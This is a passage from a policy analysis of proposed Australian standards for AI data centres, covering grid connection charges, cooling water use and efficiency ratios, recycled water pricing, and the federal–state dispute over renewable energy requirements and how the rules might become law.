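Developers could avoid some of these costs by building elsewhere. Transgrid is steering them towards regional areas such as the Hunter and the Riverina, and the New South Wales fee is A$100,000 per megawatt lower outside the main coastal cities. The example facility would save A$10 million once. That may not persuade operators who need to be near their customers to respond quickly, but AI training can usually be done farther away.

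The AEMC's fourth recommendation to ministers would offer speed instead. Developers care a great deal about how soon they can open, so the AEMC proposes quicker connections for three kinds of project:

- **Beside an existing wind or solar farm that has to hold back output.** The network company could reuse earlier studies of the site and apply standard tests.
- **Behind a new battery or other firm plant that smooths the load.** Only the plant facing the grid would have to meet the technical standards, so the data centre behind it would not need a separate assessment.
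- **With an agreement to cut demand when the network is congested.** The network company could assess the site on the power it would actually draw at those times instead of its full capacity.

All three would be voluntary. The AEMC also wants each state to keep a plan of suitable sites that considers water and other infrastructure as well as the grid. This could prevent an expensive mistake, since a place with plenty of spare transmission capacity may have very little water.

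*Site it Right*, a June 2026 study by the Carbon Zero Initiative, found that 29 per cent of installed wind and solar capacity in regional New South Wales was curtailed (held back) or lost in 2025. The AEMC cites this finding to illustrate the energy that co-located data centres could use.

A data centre could not use all of that. The figure includes losses on the way to customers and output held back because of market conditions, as well as output that the network could not carry. If a 300 MW solar farm lost 29 per cent of its potential output, the loss would be about 190,000 MWh a year, or 31 per cent of what the example facility uses. All of it would come in daylight, and at midday the surplus could easily exceed the facility's 70 MW. The facility would still need the grid, or a very large battery, every night. Co-location can ease congestion and make use of cheap energy, but a remote site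 with a weak connection could need new lines to supply it on winter evenings.

The rules would also have to specify whether energy from an existing solar farm next to a data centre counts as behind-the-meter generation. Until they do, developers won't know whether building beside one would save them money on certificates.

National Cabinet's August agreement includes land use among the matters for national standards. Until the federal bill appears, it is unclear whether that means a list of preferred zones, conditions on each site or common tests for state planners to apply. A federal standard would probably work best as a minimum that fits into the states' planning approvals. It could stop a developer from choosing a poor site even if the developer is willing to pay, which none of the incentives above would do.

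### Unknown charges and unbuilt lines

Developers object that they may have to commit to a project before they know what the grid will cost them. Bowen did not specify in his requests how the new rules would treat applications already under way, and Mallesons expects governments would prefer to include them. Charges could also rise after the investment decision, because Bowen wants developers to cover cost overruns. If the owner of the example facility agreed to a A$60 million upgrade that eventually cost A$90 million, it would owe another A$30 million when the building might already be half finished.

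The objection is reasonable, but somebody has to pay for the overrun. Households have no control over it, and the data centre's owner has little, because the network company plans the work and hires the contractors. Passing every overrun to the owner would protect households but leave the network company with little reason to keep costs down. The AEMC could set a limit in each connection agreement. The owner would pay overruns up to the limit, and the network company would pay at least part of the rest.

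The New South Wales fee is easier to plan for because the state could change the rate at most once every two years, and the developer would know the amount before signing. But the developer may also have to pay for specific upgrades, and Mallesons notes that the two charges appear to overlap. The government would need to separate them clearly or risk charging developers twice for the same power line.

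The fee also may not raise enough. If developers took up all of Transgrid's extra 2 GW and paid the full Sydney rate of A$200,000 per megawatt, the state would collect A$400 million. Bringing Sydney Ring South forward costs A$1 billion, and the state would need fees on 5 GW to cover that. Data centres will also pay ordinary network charges, so the shortfall would be less than A$600 million, but the rate still does not look excessive.

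The fee would go into a state fund and would not itself give a developer new capacity. A transmission project would still need land, approvals, equipment and several years of construction. Higher charges can discourage weak projects and protect other customers, but for a developer that is ready to pay, the wait for a line or substation could matter more than the fee.

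## Limiting water use

Albanese promised that large data centres would have to minimise their water use and that their owners would pay for any extra water infrastructure. Clayton Utz expects the standards to require operators to maximise water efficiency as well. None of these proposed requirements includes a limit on water use. A data centre can run on very little water if it uses more electricity, so the bill will have to specify how far owners must cut water use.

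PM&C's September consultation paper covers water under a heading taken from the March Expectations, "innovative, efficient and sustainable solutions to minimise water use". Mills and International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) both reported on the paper's water requirements without mentioning a limit in litres. The NSW Government's *NSW Data Centre Guidelines* (2026) does include figures, which are an obvious starting point for a national limit.

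### How cooling uses water

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The computing equipment in the example facility gives off about 56 MW of heat, as much as 28,000 household heaters of 2 kW each, and the cooling system has to move it outdoors.

**Evaporative cooling** removes heat with the least electricity. Warm water from the building runs through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries heat away. Evaporating a litre removes about 0.67 kWh of heat, so each kilowatt-hour of computing needs about 1.5 litres. The minerals in the water stay behind, so the operator has to regularly drain some of the water to the sewer and replace it, which can bring the total to about 1.8 litres. According to the NSW Government's *NSW Data Centre Consultation Paper* (2026), data centres' wastewater is of poorer quality than most customers'.

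**Air cooling** uses almost no water. Fans and radiators are enough in cool weather, but on warmer days a data centre needs chillers, which work like large refrigerators. Chillers draw the most power on hot afternoons, when households are also running their air conditioners.

**Closed-loop liquid cooling** pumps water or another coolant past the chips in sealed pipes. Liquid carries heat much better than air does, so it suits tightly packed AI chips, and the pumps need little power. The coolant can often be fairly warm, which reduces the need for chillers. The loop rarely needs topping up, but the site still evaporates a lot of water if a cooling tower removes the heat from the loop. Australia's capital city lord mayors want water utilities and planners to require closed-loop systems, according to CCCLM's *Data Centres Communique*. To limit water use, such a rule would also have to cover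 the cooling equipment outside the building.

Many sites combine methods, using air for most of the year and water on hot days.

Owners will find it hard to change a data centre's cooling system after it is built. Novo (2026), in *Australia sets the rules*, argued that the choice of cooling fixes a data centre's water use for 20 to 30 years because cooling is so integral to the design. Replacing cooling towers with chillers takes roof space and electrical capacity that the site may not have, and the servers have to keep running during the work. A water limit will therefore be most effective if developers know it before they design the building.

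### Trading water for electricity

The industry measures cooling with two ratios, and lower is better for both. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a perfect score is 1. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a site uses for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses.

At a PUE of 1.25, the example facility's computing uses 490,560 MWh of the 613,200 MWh the site draws each year. The site would use about 883 million litres of water a year at a WUE of 1.8, which is roughly what year-round evaporative cooling requires, and about 98 million litres at a WUE of 0.2.

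Improving one ratio can make the other worse, since less evaporation usually means more work for the chillers. The New South Wales guidelines therefore give developers two options. A site may have a PUE of up to 1.25 with a WUE of up to 1.0, or a WUE of up to 1.6 if the water is not of drinking quality. Or it may have a PUE of up to 1.3 if its WUE is no more than 0.44. The table applies these limits to the example facility, assuming the same amount of computing in each case.

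| Option | PUE | WUE | Electricity a year (MWh) | Water a year (million litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | 1.25 | 1.0 | 613,200 | 491 |
| Non-drinking water | 1.25 | 1.6 | 613,200 | 785 |
| Low water use | 1.30 | 0.44 | 637,728 | 216 |

Moving from the first option to the third saves 275 million litres of water and uses another 24,528 MWh of electricity, or one kilowatt-hour for every 11 litres saved. If electricity and certificates together cost A$80 per MWh, as in the earlier wind farm example, the owner pays about A$2 million a year more. That is roughly A$7 per thousand litres saved, before the cost of equipment, so evaporating water saves the owner money wherever water costs less than that.

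The net generator rule would strengthen that incentive. Under the third option, the owner would need 24,528 more renewable certificates each year, equivalent to the output of another 8 MW of wind capacity. If the grid connection could not supply the extra electricity, the owner would have to give up almost 4 per cent of the site's computing. A strict energy standard without a water standard could therefore push developers towards cooling towers.

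The New South Wales ceilings are moderately demanding. Recent large projects in the state had an average PUE of 1.3, and nine of 12 proposed projects had an average WUE of 1.0. A project with both of those values would meet none of the options in the table unless it reduced its PUE to 1.25 or its WUE to 0.44. A developer can also exceed the WUE ceiling by agreement with its water utility, for example by paying for water savings elsewhere.

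The ceilings apply to a site's design, assuming average weather and computing equipment running at full load. A data centre may take years to fill, and its cooling may be less efficient in the meantime. The guidelines call for smart water meters, which would measure a site's actual use, but the state would still have to compare the readings with the design.

Because WUE is a ratio, a site that doubles its computing can double its water use without changing its score. A ceiling on WUE makes each data centre more efficient but does not cap the total water a city's data centres use.

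### How much water data centres could use

Data centres currently use little water compared with other users. In W.Media's *NSW data centre water debate turns on who pays for peak demand* (2026), Sydney Water, the city's state-owned utility, put their use at about 3.5 billion litres a year, less than 1 per cent of Greater Sydney's demand. The example facility that evaporates water year-round would alone increase data centre use by a quarter.

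Forecasts of data centres' water use in Sydney differ enormously. AirTrunk's *Data Centres as Enabling Infrastructure* (2025), prepared for the industry by the consultancy Mandala, put their share of the city's water at 0.7 per cent, rising to 1.9 per cent in 2030. Sydney Water projected 250 million litres a day by 2035, according to In the Cove's *Cluster Boom* (2025). By September 2026, the utility was saying that data centres could add up to 20 to 25 per cent to the city's total demand by 2035. An earlier Sydney Water estimate, cited by Novo, of 15 to 20 per cent of total supply by the same year is nearly the same forecast, because a 25 per cent addition to demand would make up 20 per cent of the new total.

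AEMO's electricity forecasts provide a rough check, because data centres that use more power have more heat to remove. The last two rows of the table assume that data centres' water use in Sydney grows as fast as their electricity use across the NEM. The percentages are shares of a city total of about 500 billion litres a year, which is Sydney Water's 3.5 billion litres divided by Mandala's 0.7 per cent.

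| Estimate for Sydney | Water a year (billion litres) | Compared with the city's present use |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres today | 3.5 | 0.7% |
| Mandala, 2030 | About 9.5 | 1.9% |
| Sydney Water, 2035, at 250 million litres every day | 91 | 18% |
| Sydney Water, 2035, latest upper estimate | 100–125 | 20–25% |
| In step with central electricity forecast, 2036 | 23 | 5% |
| In step with highest electricity forecast, 2036 | 36 | 7% |

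The same method gives 10.6 billion litres for 2030, close to Mandala's figure. Sydney Water's projections are several times higher than even the highest electricity forecast implies. They could be right if Sydney's data centres grow much faster than the rest of the market or rely more on evaporation than existing ones do. More likely, they include projects nobody will build, or 250 million litres is what the network must supply on a hot day.

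Water companies have the same trouble with speculative applications as electricity networks. Energy utilities told the New South Wales government that only about 20 per cent of the data centre applications in their pipelines were likely to proceed. If the same share of the projects behind the 250 million litres went ahead, they would use about 18 billion litres a year, not far below the central estimate in the table. The government wants the water and energy sectors to use common assumptions about unbuilt projects and how quickly sites fill. This would be an inexpensive improvement, and it should come before anyone commits to treatment plants sized for a fifth of Sydney's demand.

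The Water Services Association of Australia, which represents the utilities, reported in December 2025 that developers had asked for between 5 and 40 million litres a day. The top figure is up to 20 times what the largest existing drinking-water customer uses. Pursuit's *What AI data centres really mean for Australia's water supply* points out that 40 million litres is the most a connection could supply and doesn't indicate normal use. A site would need more than 900 MW of computing running constantly to evaporate that much every day.

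Mandala expects data centres' share of Melbourne's water to rise from 0.2 per cent to 0.9 per cent in 2030. Greater Western Water, which serves the city's western suburbs, had 19 data centre applications on hand, according to The Guardian's *Thirsty work*. Local environment groups fear data centres will make the city rely more on desalinated water and leave less water for rivers.

Operators reply that their total water use is tiny. The industry body Data Centres Australia puts it at about 0.04 per cent of national consumption, IT Brief Australia reported. This percentage is based on Mandala's figure of 5.5 billion litres a year, a seventh of what public swimming pools use. That implies a national total of about 13,750 billion litres, more than 27 times Sydney's use, so the total must include farm irrigation. Most of that water could never reach a data centre in Western Sydney, and farmers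 do not need it treated to drinking standard. The operators are right that data centres use a small share of the country's water today, but that share is a poor guide to whether a particular suburb has enough treated water and large enough pipes for several new sites.

Operators' claims are also hard to verify. EconoTimes' *Unsustainable* (2026) argued that Australia lacks the data to judge how much water its data centres will use. Planning applications in New South Wales have not had to specify a WUE, and the state acknowledged in March that precise forecasts of water demand were not readily available at the planning stage.

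### Recycled water

Using a litre of recycled water strains a city's supply less than using a litre of drinking water. Utilities can produce recycled water from sewage or stormwater even in a drought, and cooling towers do not need water fit to drink. In coastal cities, recycling also reduces the wastewater that utilities have to treat and pump out to sea, which can postpone expensive upgrades.

Under the New South Wales guidelines, sites with evaporative or similar cooling should cool entirely with recycled water, or have a clear agreement with their utility to move to a supply that does not depend on rain. The looser WUE ceiling of 1.6 allows for the extra water that cooling may need when it uses recycled water instead of drinking water. Recycled water often contains more dissolved minerals, so operators have to drain and replace it more often.

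Most of Sydney's data centres still rely on drinking water, and the city would need new treatment plants and pipes to switch them to recycled water. Sydney Water gives recycled water priority where it is available and practical, and allows drinking water as a temporary or backup supply. Its guidelines set no deadline for the switch, so temporary use could last many years. Until a developer has recycled water, it must offset all the drinking water it uses. It can do this by paying for new supply or for programs that save water elsewhere, or it can install a closed-loop system instead.

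Offsets raise the same difficulty as renewable certificates. If a developer pays to fix leaks that the utility was about to fix anyway, the payment frees no extra water. The state would need a rule defining which savings count as new.

Recycled water also has other possible users. Under the guidelines, a data centre's water supply must not harm farming in agricultural areas. This condition is sensible if developers follow Transgrid's advice and build in regions such as the Riverina. Data Centres Australia says its members are moving towards non-drinking water but depend on utilities to provide it at a workable price. That is a fair point about a duty to use recycled water, since owners cannot meet it where no pipe supplies the water.

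### Yearly totals and hot days

A data centre that uses little water over a year can still need a lot on a few days. Suppose the version of the example facility that uses 98 million litres a year relies on air except on its 40 hottest days, when it cools entirely by evaporation. On each of those days, it needs about 2.4 million litres, the same as the version that evaporates water all year and uses nine times as much in total. The utility has to provide the same pipes and treatment capacity for both, and households also use a lot of water on the hottest days.

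Data Centres Australia wants infrastructure charges to depend more on average use. It told New South Wales's price regulator that peak figures reflect rare combinations of extreme weather and cooling settings, and that operators can reduce peaks by storing water on site in tanks filled at night. Storage would help with a hot afternoon, since a single day's supply for the example facility would fill about one Olympic pool. But the low-water version would need to store more than 21 million litres, or between eight and nine pools, to get through ten such days on a pipe sized for its yearly average. A developer willing to build that much storage should pay a lower charge, while others should pay for the capacity they expect to have on the hottest days, even if they seldom use it.

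The New South Wales guidelines require a data centre that is waiting for recycled water to be able to cut its water use when the government imposes restrictions during a drought, perhaps with a hybrid system that needs very little water. The site would then rely on its chillers and draw more electricity, possibly during a heatwave, when the grid has the least spare capacity. The owner's grid connection and firm contracts would need to allow for this extra demand, so regulators have good reason to assess water and power together.

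### Who sets the rules and prices now

State governments and water utilities make most of the decisions about data centres' water use. The March Expectations cover water but are voluntary. In New South Wales, a developer must show in its planning application whether it complies with the state's guidelines. The planning consent then requires the developer to keep its commitments, so a water usage effectiveness (WUE) target can become enforceable for that site. *The Sustainable Data Centre Action Plan* (Victorian Government, 2026) sets out Victoria's framework and has a chapter on protecting drinking water.

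Energy and water utilities do not think the existing law is enough. In submissions to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry, they urged the government to limit data centres' use of shared electricity and drinking water, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Australian utilities warn data centre demand risks pushing up household bills* (2026).

The Independent Pricing and Regulatory Tribunal (IPART) sets the maximum prices that Sydney Water, Hunter Water and two smaller suppliers in New South Wales can charge. Data centre developers there already pay the full cost of pipes that directly serve their sites, plus a contribution that varies by location. These charges don't fully cover the costs to the wider system. Data centres can open faster than new suburbs, so they may use up spare capacity that a utility built for future households, which the utility then has to replace sooner. The NSW Government's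 *NSW Data Centre Policy Framework* (2026) says that data centres also cost more to serve because they need large volumes and a more reliable supply.

The state has therefore asked IPART to recommend how data centre operators should pay the upfront and continuing costs of their water. According to IPART's *Review of the water pricing framework for data centres* (2026), the new arrangements should avoid "an undue burden on existing and future water customers". A separate IPART review covers what all developers pay to connect. Together, the reviews could settle whether charges are based on peak or average use, and whether the first data centre in an area can recover some of its costs from later arrivals.

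The data centre review had not begun by late November 2026. IPART's *Draft Terms of Reference* (2026) records 65 submissions on what the review should cover, but IPART cannot start until the government provides final terms. Under the guidelines, until new prices apply, developers should protect other customers through whatever agreements their utility can negotiate, such as paying for works in advance or committing to minimum charges.

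### What a national standard could require

Charging the full cost would keep the promise that data centres pay for extra infrastructure, but it may do less to minimise water use. On the earlier figures, water would have to cost about A$7 per thousand litres before the example facility's owner saved money by switching to the low-water option, and a company in a hurry to open might pay even more. An owner could therefore pay every cost it caused and still evaporate 883 million litres a year.

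A ceiling on water usage effectiveness (WUE) would directly affect how data centres are designed. The Water Services Association has called for national efficiency standards for new data centres, according to W.Media's *Water industry urges national water-efficiency standards for ANZ data centres* (2025). The Australian Water Association (AWA) wants governments to set and enforce targets for both WUE and power usage effectiveness (PUE). Both are needed because a water target alone would encourage developers to waste electricity, while an energy target alone would encourage them to evaporate more water.

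A single national limit would be too strict in some places and too loose in others. A site with plenty of recycled water can reasonably evaporate more than one that shares a small river with farms. Parliament could set a minimum standard and let states tighten it where water is scarce, similar to how New South Wales already varies its limit by type of water. The standard should also include a daily maximum, because a WUE limit does not cap water use on hot days.

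The Concerned Waterways Alliance, a network of Victorian community and environment groups, would go further and ban the use of drinking water for cooling. A ban would protect the supply, and developers could still build with air cooling or closed loops that do not feed a cooling tower. But it would increase electricity use and, until recycled water arrived, rule out evaporative cooling even where a city had drinking water to spare. Requiring data centres to use recycled water once a connection is available, with a fixed date for the change, would achieve much of the same result at lower cost.

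Reporting is the easiest of these tools to introduce. New South Wales asks developers for their average and maximum water use but keeps the figures confidential because they could reveal commercial plans. Confidentiality is reasonable for a project still looking for customers, but harder to justify for a data centre that has been open for several years. A federal law could require each large site to publish its yearly water use, its highest daily use and how much was recycled. The law could also cover existing sites, since they would need only meters.

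The 30 MW threshold in the consultation paper works less well for water than for energy. A data centre with a 25 MW connection, running at 70 per cent of capacity with a PUE of 1.25 and a WUE of 1.8, would use about 221 million litres a year. That is slightly more than the example facility, whose connection is four times the size, would use on the low-water option. Yet only the example facility would have to comply with the federal water rules. A separate threshold in litres, perhaps based on the daily supply a developer asks its utility for, would cover the sites that place the most demand on a city's water supply.

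## How the standards would become law, and the dispute with Queensland and the Northern Territory

The states control planning, water supply and most electricity law, so the federal government can't deliver everything Albanese promised with a single Act and needs their help with some of it. Queensland and the Northern Territory have refused to support the requirement for new renewable energy.

### What a federal law can do

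Australia's Constitution lists the subjects on which the federal Parliament can make laws, and electricity, planning and water supply are not among them. The NEM therefore runs on a uniform law that five states and the Australian Capital Territory have each adopted, as Reid and colleagues explain. A state can also depart from that law. The New South Wales bill, for example, would let that state set aside some of the standard rules on network prices and access. Queensland could in principle use the same method to weaken a national market rule it disliked.

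The federal Parliament has power to make laws about corporations, and companies own nearly all large data centres. In 2006 the High Court upheld a national workplace law that relied mainly on this power, even though the states had long regulated much of that field. A valid federal law prevails over an inconsistent state law. The government therefore has a reasonable case for imposing duties directly on data centre companies.

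The Commonwealth has less power to make a state government act. Bowen consistently said it could "override" states that would not require data centres to add firmed renewable generation. Clayton Utz wrote that "it is not clear whether this would have been possible". Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules*, expected that a federal law intervening directly in state energy markets would be tested.

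A federal Act would be far easier to challenge if it ordered Queensland to change its electricity law than if it regulated data centre owners directly. For instance, an Act could require the owner of the example facility to surrender 613,200 certificates a year, and Queensland's government would not have to do anything.

This makes the certificate scheme the government's safest tool. The REGO scheme already exists under federal law, and the Renewable Energy Target has required electricity retailers across the country to surrender certificates since 2001. The AEMC advised that a federal duty to surrender certificates could apply nationally. It would then cover Western Australia and the Northern Territory, where the NEM's rules on firm contracts would not apply.

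The federal government can also attach conditions when it approves foreign investments, and Clayton Utz advises foreign investors to allow for the new standards in their applications. Such conditions could influence the large American companies wherever they build in Australia, but they wouldn't apply to developers that don't need this approval.

The Northern Territory has less constitutional protection than Queensland, because the federal Parliament can make laws for a territory on any subject. Parliament used this power in 1997 to override the Territory's law on euthanasia. The obstacles to imposing a renewable energy rule there are mostly political.

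For water and land use, the government says in PM&C's consultation paper that its standards will "complement, not duplicate" state and territory approvals. Clayton Utz takes this to mean that developers will have to satisfy both, so a state could still refuse a project that met every federal standard.

### From the July vote to "no carve-outs"

Energy ministers met online on 28 July 2026. Most supported the federal plan to legislate and agreed that data centres should offset their demand with new renewable generation in the same state or territory. States could add stricter rules. Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed the agreement at every substantive vote, according to PV Tech.

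The communique, as Reid and colleagues quote it, would require local generation "unless the jurisdiction opts out of this requirement". On its own, that wording might let any state opt out, but PV Tech describes a narrower right, for jurisdictions too small to host their own renewables. The narrower right would not help Queensland, which has plenty of room for wind and solar farms.

On 5 August, Bowen said the government would use every available federal power. By 25 August, he had indicated that it would legislate whether or not the states agreed. Stanciuc called this a meaningful change because the original framework gave every state and territory a veto. Dan Tehan, the federal opposition's energy spokesperson, asked, "How is Chris Bowen going to nationalise this?" and suggested that the government might rely on its power over corporations and face a constitutional challenge.

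National Cabinet met the next day, and all nine governments supported consistent mandatory standards for energy, water and land use. Clayton Utz described this as their first commitment to a common set. Their statement omitted the renewable energy requirement, as w.media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* (2026) pointed out. The states had therefore avoided endorsing the requirement in dispute, although the federal government still planned to legislate.

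Accounts of what the leaders had agreed soon differed. Albanese said they had accommodated the differences between states "in a flexible way". Information Age reported that the plan would not force Queensland and the Northern Territory to mandate renewable energy. SBS News' *Australia wants more data centres* (2026) called the outcome a backdown, but also reported that the South Australian premier, Peter Malinauskas, said leaders had agreed renewables would be the main source of power for future data centres. The Victorian Government later said it had supported the position and helped shape it. According to *After Anthony Albanese's fold on data centres* (Hannam, 2026), even some state governments were trying to make sense of the result.

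Bowen was firmer on 28 August, when he rejected the suggestion that states and territories run by the conservative Coalition parties had won exemptions for fossil fuels (Hannam, 2026, *"No carve-outs" for states over renewables mandate for data centres*). He told ABC News that the government was legislating consistent standards "with no exceptions and no carve-outs". In the same answer, he said the only change was that a state-owned electricity company could apply to the Commonwealth to supply a data centre if it believed it could do so more cheaply than renewables.

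That is a limited exception. Reid and colleagues concluded that there would be no blanket exemption, but that individual jurisdictions could apply to rely on cheaper existing generation, including fossil fuels.

### Energy choice and national consistency

Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, argues that "we should choose the energy mix, not a minister in Canberra". He told the state parliament that Queensland can offer gas, coal-fired power and renewables. He wants national rules that are "technology neutral", favouring no energy source over another.

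A technology-neutral rule could take two forms. It could require data centres to pay for new generation of any kind. A new gas power station could then supply the grid with at least as much energy as a data centre drew, which would keep Albanese's net generator promise but drop the renewable part. Or the rule could let data centres buy power from existing coal plants, which would add no generating capacity. Crisafulli's argument for choice supports either form, but only the first would address the pressure that data centres put on supply.

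Queensland's choices also affect other states. Transmission lines connect it to New South Wales, so a large new load in Queensland can raise wholesale prices on both sides of the border.

The Northern Territory has a better argument for separate treatment because its grids are not connected to the NEM, so a data centre in Darwin would not raise power prices in Sydney. The chief minister, Lia Finocchiaro, accepts a consistent national approach to water, location and data security, but objects to Canberra overruling the Territory on energy and investment. The isolation of the Territory's grids also increases the risk to its own customers. Demand on the largest grid peaks at only a few hundred megawatts, so the example facility's 70 MW would be a major addition, and no neighbouring state could help in a shortage.

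The federal government's main argument for national standards is consistency. Albanese said he did not want "eight different systems operating around the country". The government had earlier said it would legislate to stop states competing for data centres by offering weaker energy requirements, according to w.media. The Productivity Commission, which advises the federal government on economic policy, supports a national approach for a similar reason. In *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions*, it warned that one state might try to gain the benefits of data centres or avoid their costs at the expense of the country as a whole.

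At the earlier illustrative certificate price of A$15, the example facility's owner would save about A$9.2 million a year by building where no certificate duty applied. That would probably not be enough to move an operator that needs to be close to customers in Sydney, but it might move a company training AI models, which has more choice of location.

The Coalition objects to the cost. Before National Cabinet met, its federal leader at the time, Angus Taylor, argued that a plan that was not technology neutral would "raise the cost of energy for all Australians". His argument is plausible if an existing power station has spare output that costs little to produce. It is less convincing where supply is already tight, since wholesale prices rose sharply in the modelling for the Clean Energy Finance Corporation when new renewables did not keep up with data centres.

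Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young said the August agreement had opened the door to "a fossil fuel free-for-all". Before the August meeting, Climate Council chief executive Amanda McKenzie said Queensland's opposition was out of step with Queenslanders, and cited polling in which 82 per cent of Australians wanted governments to make new data centres pay for enough extra renewable energy and storage to match their consumption. A YouGov survey of 1,624 people in July also found 69 per cent support for strict, mandatory energy and water standards.

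The polling shows that the general idea is popular nationally, but Queenslanders may think differently. People who agree that data centres should pay for renewables also may not agree that the federal government should overrule a state.

### How the state-owned company exception might work

A state-owned company would have to make its case to the federal government, according to Net Zero Compare. The AER would assess whether the non-renewable option cost less, and the Commonwealth would make the final decision. Bowen said it would consider each coal or gas application individually. On that description, "free-for-all" is too strong, because a federal minister could refuse every application.

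The exception could still cover a lot of generation. The Northern Territory's electricity system is publicly owned, and the Queensland government owns much of its state's heavy electricity infrastructure. Western Australia also has a large state-owned generator and retailer, Synergy, so the exception might be used there too, although the state took no part in the dispute. A private company could not apply on the same terms, even if it could supply gas power more cheaply.

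The most important question is whether "cheaper" means cheaper for the data centre or for the state as a whole. Suppose a state-owned coal plant offers the example facility power at A$70 per MWh, while new renewables and firming would cost A$80. The data centre's owner would save about A$6.1 million a year by choosing coal, but the facility would add demand without adding supply. If this raised the wholesale price by only 20 cents per MWh in a state that uses 50 million MWh a year, other customers could pay A$10 million more a year, which exceeds the owner's saving.

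These prices are invented, but they show why the AER should compare the total cost to all customers. Comparing only the two contract prices would leave out the harm the standards are meant to prevent. The AER would also need to look several years ahead, since an old coal plant may need expensive repairs or close before the data centre does.

If the test considers only cost, emissions could have no effect on the decision. A typical black coal plant emits about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, so generating the example facility's yearly consumption from black coal would emit about 550,000 tonnes.

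The AER's part in the process also needs a legal basis. Its wholesale market role covers only the NEM, which excludes Darwin and Perth. For an application from either city, Parliament would have to give the AER new authority and access to the company's cost data, or choose another regulator.

The exception is one of three ways a state or data centre might avoid part of the plan. They differ in what they would excuse:

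| Way out | Who could use it | What it would excuse | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local generation opt-out | A state or territory too small to host enough renewables | Building the new generation locally | Energy ministers' decision, July |
| Firm contract opt-out | A state in the NEM | Some or all of the firm contract duty | AEMC advice |
| State-owned company exception | A state-owned power company | Using new renewables to supply a particular data centre | Bowen's statement, August |

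A data centre in a small territory could use the local generation opt-out and still pay for new wind or solar farms elsewhere, but the exception for state-owned companies could remove the need for any new generation. Bowen has not said whether a data centre using that exception would still have to buy certificates or hold firm contracts. If it had to buy certificates, signing a supply contract with a coal plant would do little harm, because it would still be paying for new renewables.

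### The September consultation and the "massive loophole"

The consultation paper was the government's first chance to resolve this in writing. PM&C opened the consultation on 18 September, and by that afternoon Hannam had reported criticism of a "massive loophole". The paper had raised doubts about the government's determination to power new data centres with renewables and to limit emissions and waste.

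The paper puts its energy proposals under the heading "Make a positive contribution to Australia's energy transition". If the bill used wording that broad, an owner could argue that a battery or an agreement to cut demand was enough. July's promise of at least as much energy, all of it renewable, was much easier to test. But the government had not dropped the idea. PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026), the public consultation notice, lists "energy use and renewable energy requirements" as its first topic.

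The dispute already involves a proposed data centre costing more than A$30 billion, which Hannam (2026) reported on in *Bowen test* a day before the consultation opened. Analysts said it could use as much as a fifth of its state's grid power and add significantly to emissions unless the government made it supply its own renewable energy. Exempting one project of that size could matter more than exempting dozens of ordinary data centres.

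The bill could keep the exception narrow by requiring the AER to publish its assessment and count the cost to other customers, limiting each approval to a few years, and keeping the certificate duty in place. A state-owned company could then use spare generation while new renewables are built, without committing the data centre to coal or gas for decades.

### Two routes into law

The AEMC set out two ways to turn its advice into law. Its timings start from a "trigger", such as a new Act or a formal request for a rule change, and exclude the time governments need to write and negotiate the legislation, which the AEMC did not estimate.

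| | Federal law, then rule changes | One state-based package |
|---|---|---|
| Who passes the law | Federal Parliament | South Australian Parliament |
| When certificates would start | About 12 months after the trigger | With the rest of the package |
| When firm contracts, registration and new connection rules would start | 24 to 36 months after the trigger | 24 to 36 months after the trigger |
| Who would enforce the certificate duty | Clean Energy Regulator | Possibly the AER |

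Under the federal route, Parliament would amend existing laws, such as the Future Made in Australia (Guarantee of Origin) Act 2024, to require data centres to surrender certificates. The AEMC would separately change the market's rules on firm contracts, registration and connections.

This route is faster, but it splits the standards between two legal systems and two regulators. It also relies on parts of the National Electricity Law that were written for retailers and that the AEMC considers unfit for this purpose. Penalties for breaking the firm contract rules would be limited to existing civil penalties and early disconnection, which the AEMC warns may be inadequate. The AER might also need more staff and money.

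A state-based package would put all the duties in the National Electricity Law and the rules made under it. The energy ministers would design it together, and the South Australian Parliament would pass it. The AEMC expects this package to be more coherent and easier for governments to amend, but it would take longer and leave developers uncertain in the meantime. If South Australia passed the law at the end of 2027, the full package would start between the end of 2029 and the end of 2030.

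Queensland's opposition makes the state-based package impractical for now. If changes to the shared law need unanimous agreement, as Stanciuc's account of the original framework suggests, Queensland could block them. It could not block the federal route in the same way, because the federal Parliament would pass the certificate law and the AEMC decides rule requests itself after public consultation. Queensland might still be able to opt out of the firm contract duty, because the AEMC's advice allows for that.

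The federal government appears to have chosen this route. It plans its own bill, and Bowen has already proposed a rule change on firm power. If Parliament passed the bill in mid-2027, data centres could start surrendering certificates in mid-2028. The duty to contract for firm power could follow from late 2028.

Under either route, the rules would differ across Australia. The AEMC says Western Australia may not need the firm contract duty because its market already pays for capacity. The Northern Territory would need its own arrangements. A data centre in Darwin could therefore have to buy federal certificates without showing that enough power would be available on a calm night.

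### Developments since October

The federal consultation closed on 9 October after three weeks, one week less than New South Wales had allowed for its own paper on data centres. PM&C said it would consider the responses alongside targeted meetings and continuing work with the states and territories, so governments are also negotiating the standards outside the public consultation.

Energy ministers had planned to consider rule requests in September, but Bowen's proposal on firm power did not become public until late October. In November, Hannam reported that renewable developers still disagreed over how to treat certificates, the part of the plan that federal law can most easily enforce. By early December, the government had not released a draft bill, so the exception for state-owned companies was based only on Bowen's public statements.

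South Australia has set up a royal commission on AI, which must deliver its final report by 1 July 2027. Reid and colleagues expect the commission's findings to influence national regulation, but the findings may come too late for the first version of a bill planned for early 2027.

At the July meeting, the federal government confirmed that it would strengthen data centres' reporting of energy use under the national greenhouse and energy reporting scheme. This change could go ahead without settling the dispute over fuel. Better figures would make a certificate duty easier to enforce, and would help the AER check a state-owned company's claims about the load it planned to supply.

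The bill also has to pass the Senate, where the governing Labor Party lacks a majority and will probably need votes from either the Greens or the Coalition. The Greens want to keep data centres from running on coal and gas, while the Coalition wants technology-neutral rules. The government may have to narrow the exception to win the Greens' votes or widen it to win the Coalition's.

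## What the standards could do to planned investment

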